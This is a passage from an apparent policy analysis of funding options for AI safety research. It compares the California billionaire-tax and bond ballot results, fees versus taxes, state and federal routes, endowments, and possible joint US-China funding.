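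Opponents also spent far more against the billionaire tax, Proposition 40, than against the bond, Proposition 38. More than $400 million went into Proposition 40 and two rival measures, over 90% of it against the tax (Los Angeles Times, *Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California's ultra-rich would harm the economy*, 2026). The committee against Proposition 38 had raised about $12,000. About 200 people would have paid the tax, and each had a great deal to lose, whereas the cost of the bond is spread across millions of taxpayers, none of whom had much reason to fund a campaign.

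An AI levy would fall on even fewer payers than the billionaire tax, but they would have far less money at stake. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to the campaign against the tax. KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* estimates his wealth at $231 billion, so the tax could have cost him about $11.6 billion, more than 100 times his donation. If AI companies faced a levy of $100 million a year for ten years and spent a similar share of that total to oppose it, they would spend about $9 million. They might spend much more if they expected a 0.1% levy to grow into a 3% one.

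Voters also divided by age and income. In the AP Voter Poll, most people under 30 supported Proposition 40 and about seven in ten of those aged 65 or older opposed it, according to Fox LA's *California Prop. 40 fails*. California's next science bond will be on the ballot at a presidential primary, when the mix of voters may differ. The Proposition 40 result can't show how voters would treat an AI levy, because it comes from one election in one state, with Governor Newsom and the California Democratic Party on opposite sides of the tax. KTVU also reported that Proposition 42, which restricts taxes on personal assets, had passed with 52%. That measure probably wouldn't affect a levy on company revenue.

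### Whether fees are easier to pass than taxes

Fees have a better record than taxes. New York has enacted an AI fee, while no legislature appears to have enacted a tax that funds AI safety research. A fee can't exceed the cost of the work it pays for, so companies have less reason to fear that lawmakers will use it to fund unrelated programmes. Many Republicans who have pledged to oppose tax increases can support a fee that replaces taxpayer spending on a regulator. In Congress, the committees that write AI rules can often write a regulatory fee too. A tax must go through the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, where it competes with other proposals to raise or spend money.

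Taxes are also more politically vulnerable than research fees, because their sponsors mostly justify them by predicting large job losses, while the case for testing dangerous models doesn't depend on unemployment. An analyst at the Tax Foundation, a research group, told Roll Call that the worst predictions about the job market "haven't really materialized". If they never do, support for taxing AI to help workers could fade.

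A compulsory fee usually needs a regulator that enforces mandatory duties on developers, which Trump has resisted. CAISI's testing is voluntary, so Congress would probably have to create federal duties for all large developers before charging them a fee. A tax can fund CAISI's existing voluntary work without new duties. It can also pass through reconciliation more easily than a fee, because its main effect is to raise money.

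A tax can also attract a larger coalition than a fee. Casar's bill would give its revenue to states, cities, unions and non-profits, all of which could lobby for it. A fee for safety research would mainly benefit one office and a few hundred researchers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", so opposition isn't entirely along party lines. Researchers might do better to ask for 2.5% of a popular tax than to campaign for a separate fee, though they would then depend on a bill whose revenue many other groups also want.

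State taxes may also be safer than fees if Congress overrides state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's exception for generally applicable laws could protect a tax on all digital services, including AI, more easily than a charge tied to safety reports.

The fee is easiest to pass where a legislature has already agreed to regulate developers, because it is then a small addition to a larger bill. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, so several states might copy New York's model. In Congress, where no such agreement exists, a larger appropriation is easier to pass than a fee or a tax, but it would have to be renewed every year.

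An endowment's path to passage is harder to predict. Trump has shown interest in having AI companies give "something back" to the public, and Hawley told Chalfant that he was "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund than to government ownership of technology companies. Rounds worried that the government would tie itself to one company and miss a better one. A foundation that accepted stock from several companies and sold it gradually would address that concern, but no senator has proposed one for safety research.

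### Joint funding with China

The United States and China both have large AI industries and could share the cost of some safety research, but so far they have agreed only to talk. CBS News reported that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". Neither report describes a joint research budget.

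Congress is moving towards tighter limits on technology for China. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill. Under one proposal, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. A joint laboratory would need an exemption before its Chinese researchers could use the best American hardware.

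A treaty with binding dues would also need at least 11 Republican votes if all 100 senators took part and every Democrat supported it. Each government could much more easily pay its own researchers to study an agreed problem, such as how to confirm that an AI agent caused an incident, and exchange the results. CAISI could do this within its existing budget if the administration allowed it. However, either government could stop at any time without owing the other anything.
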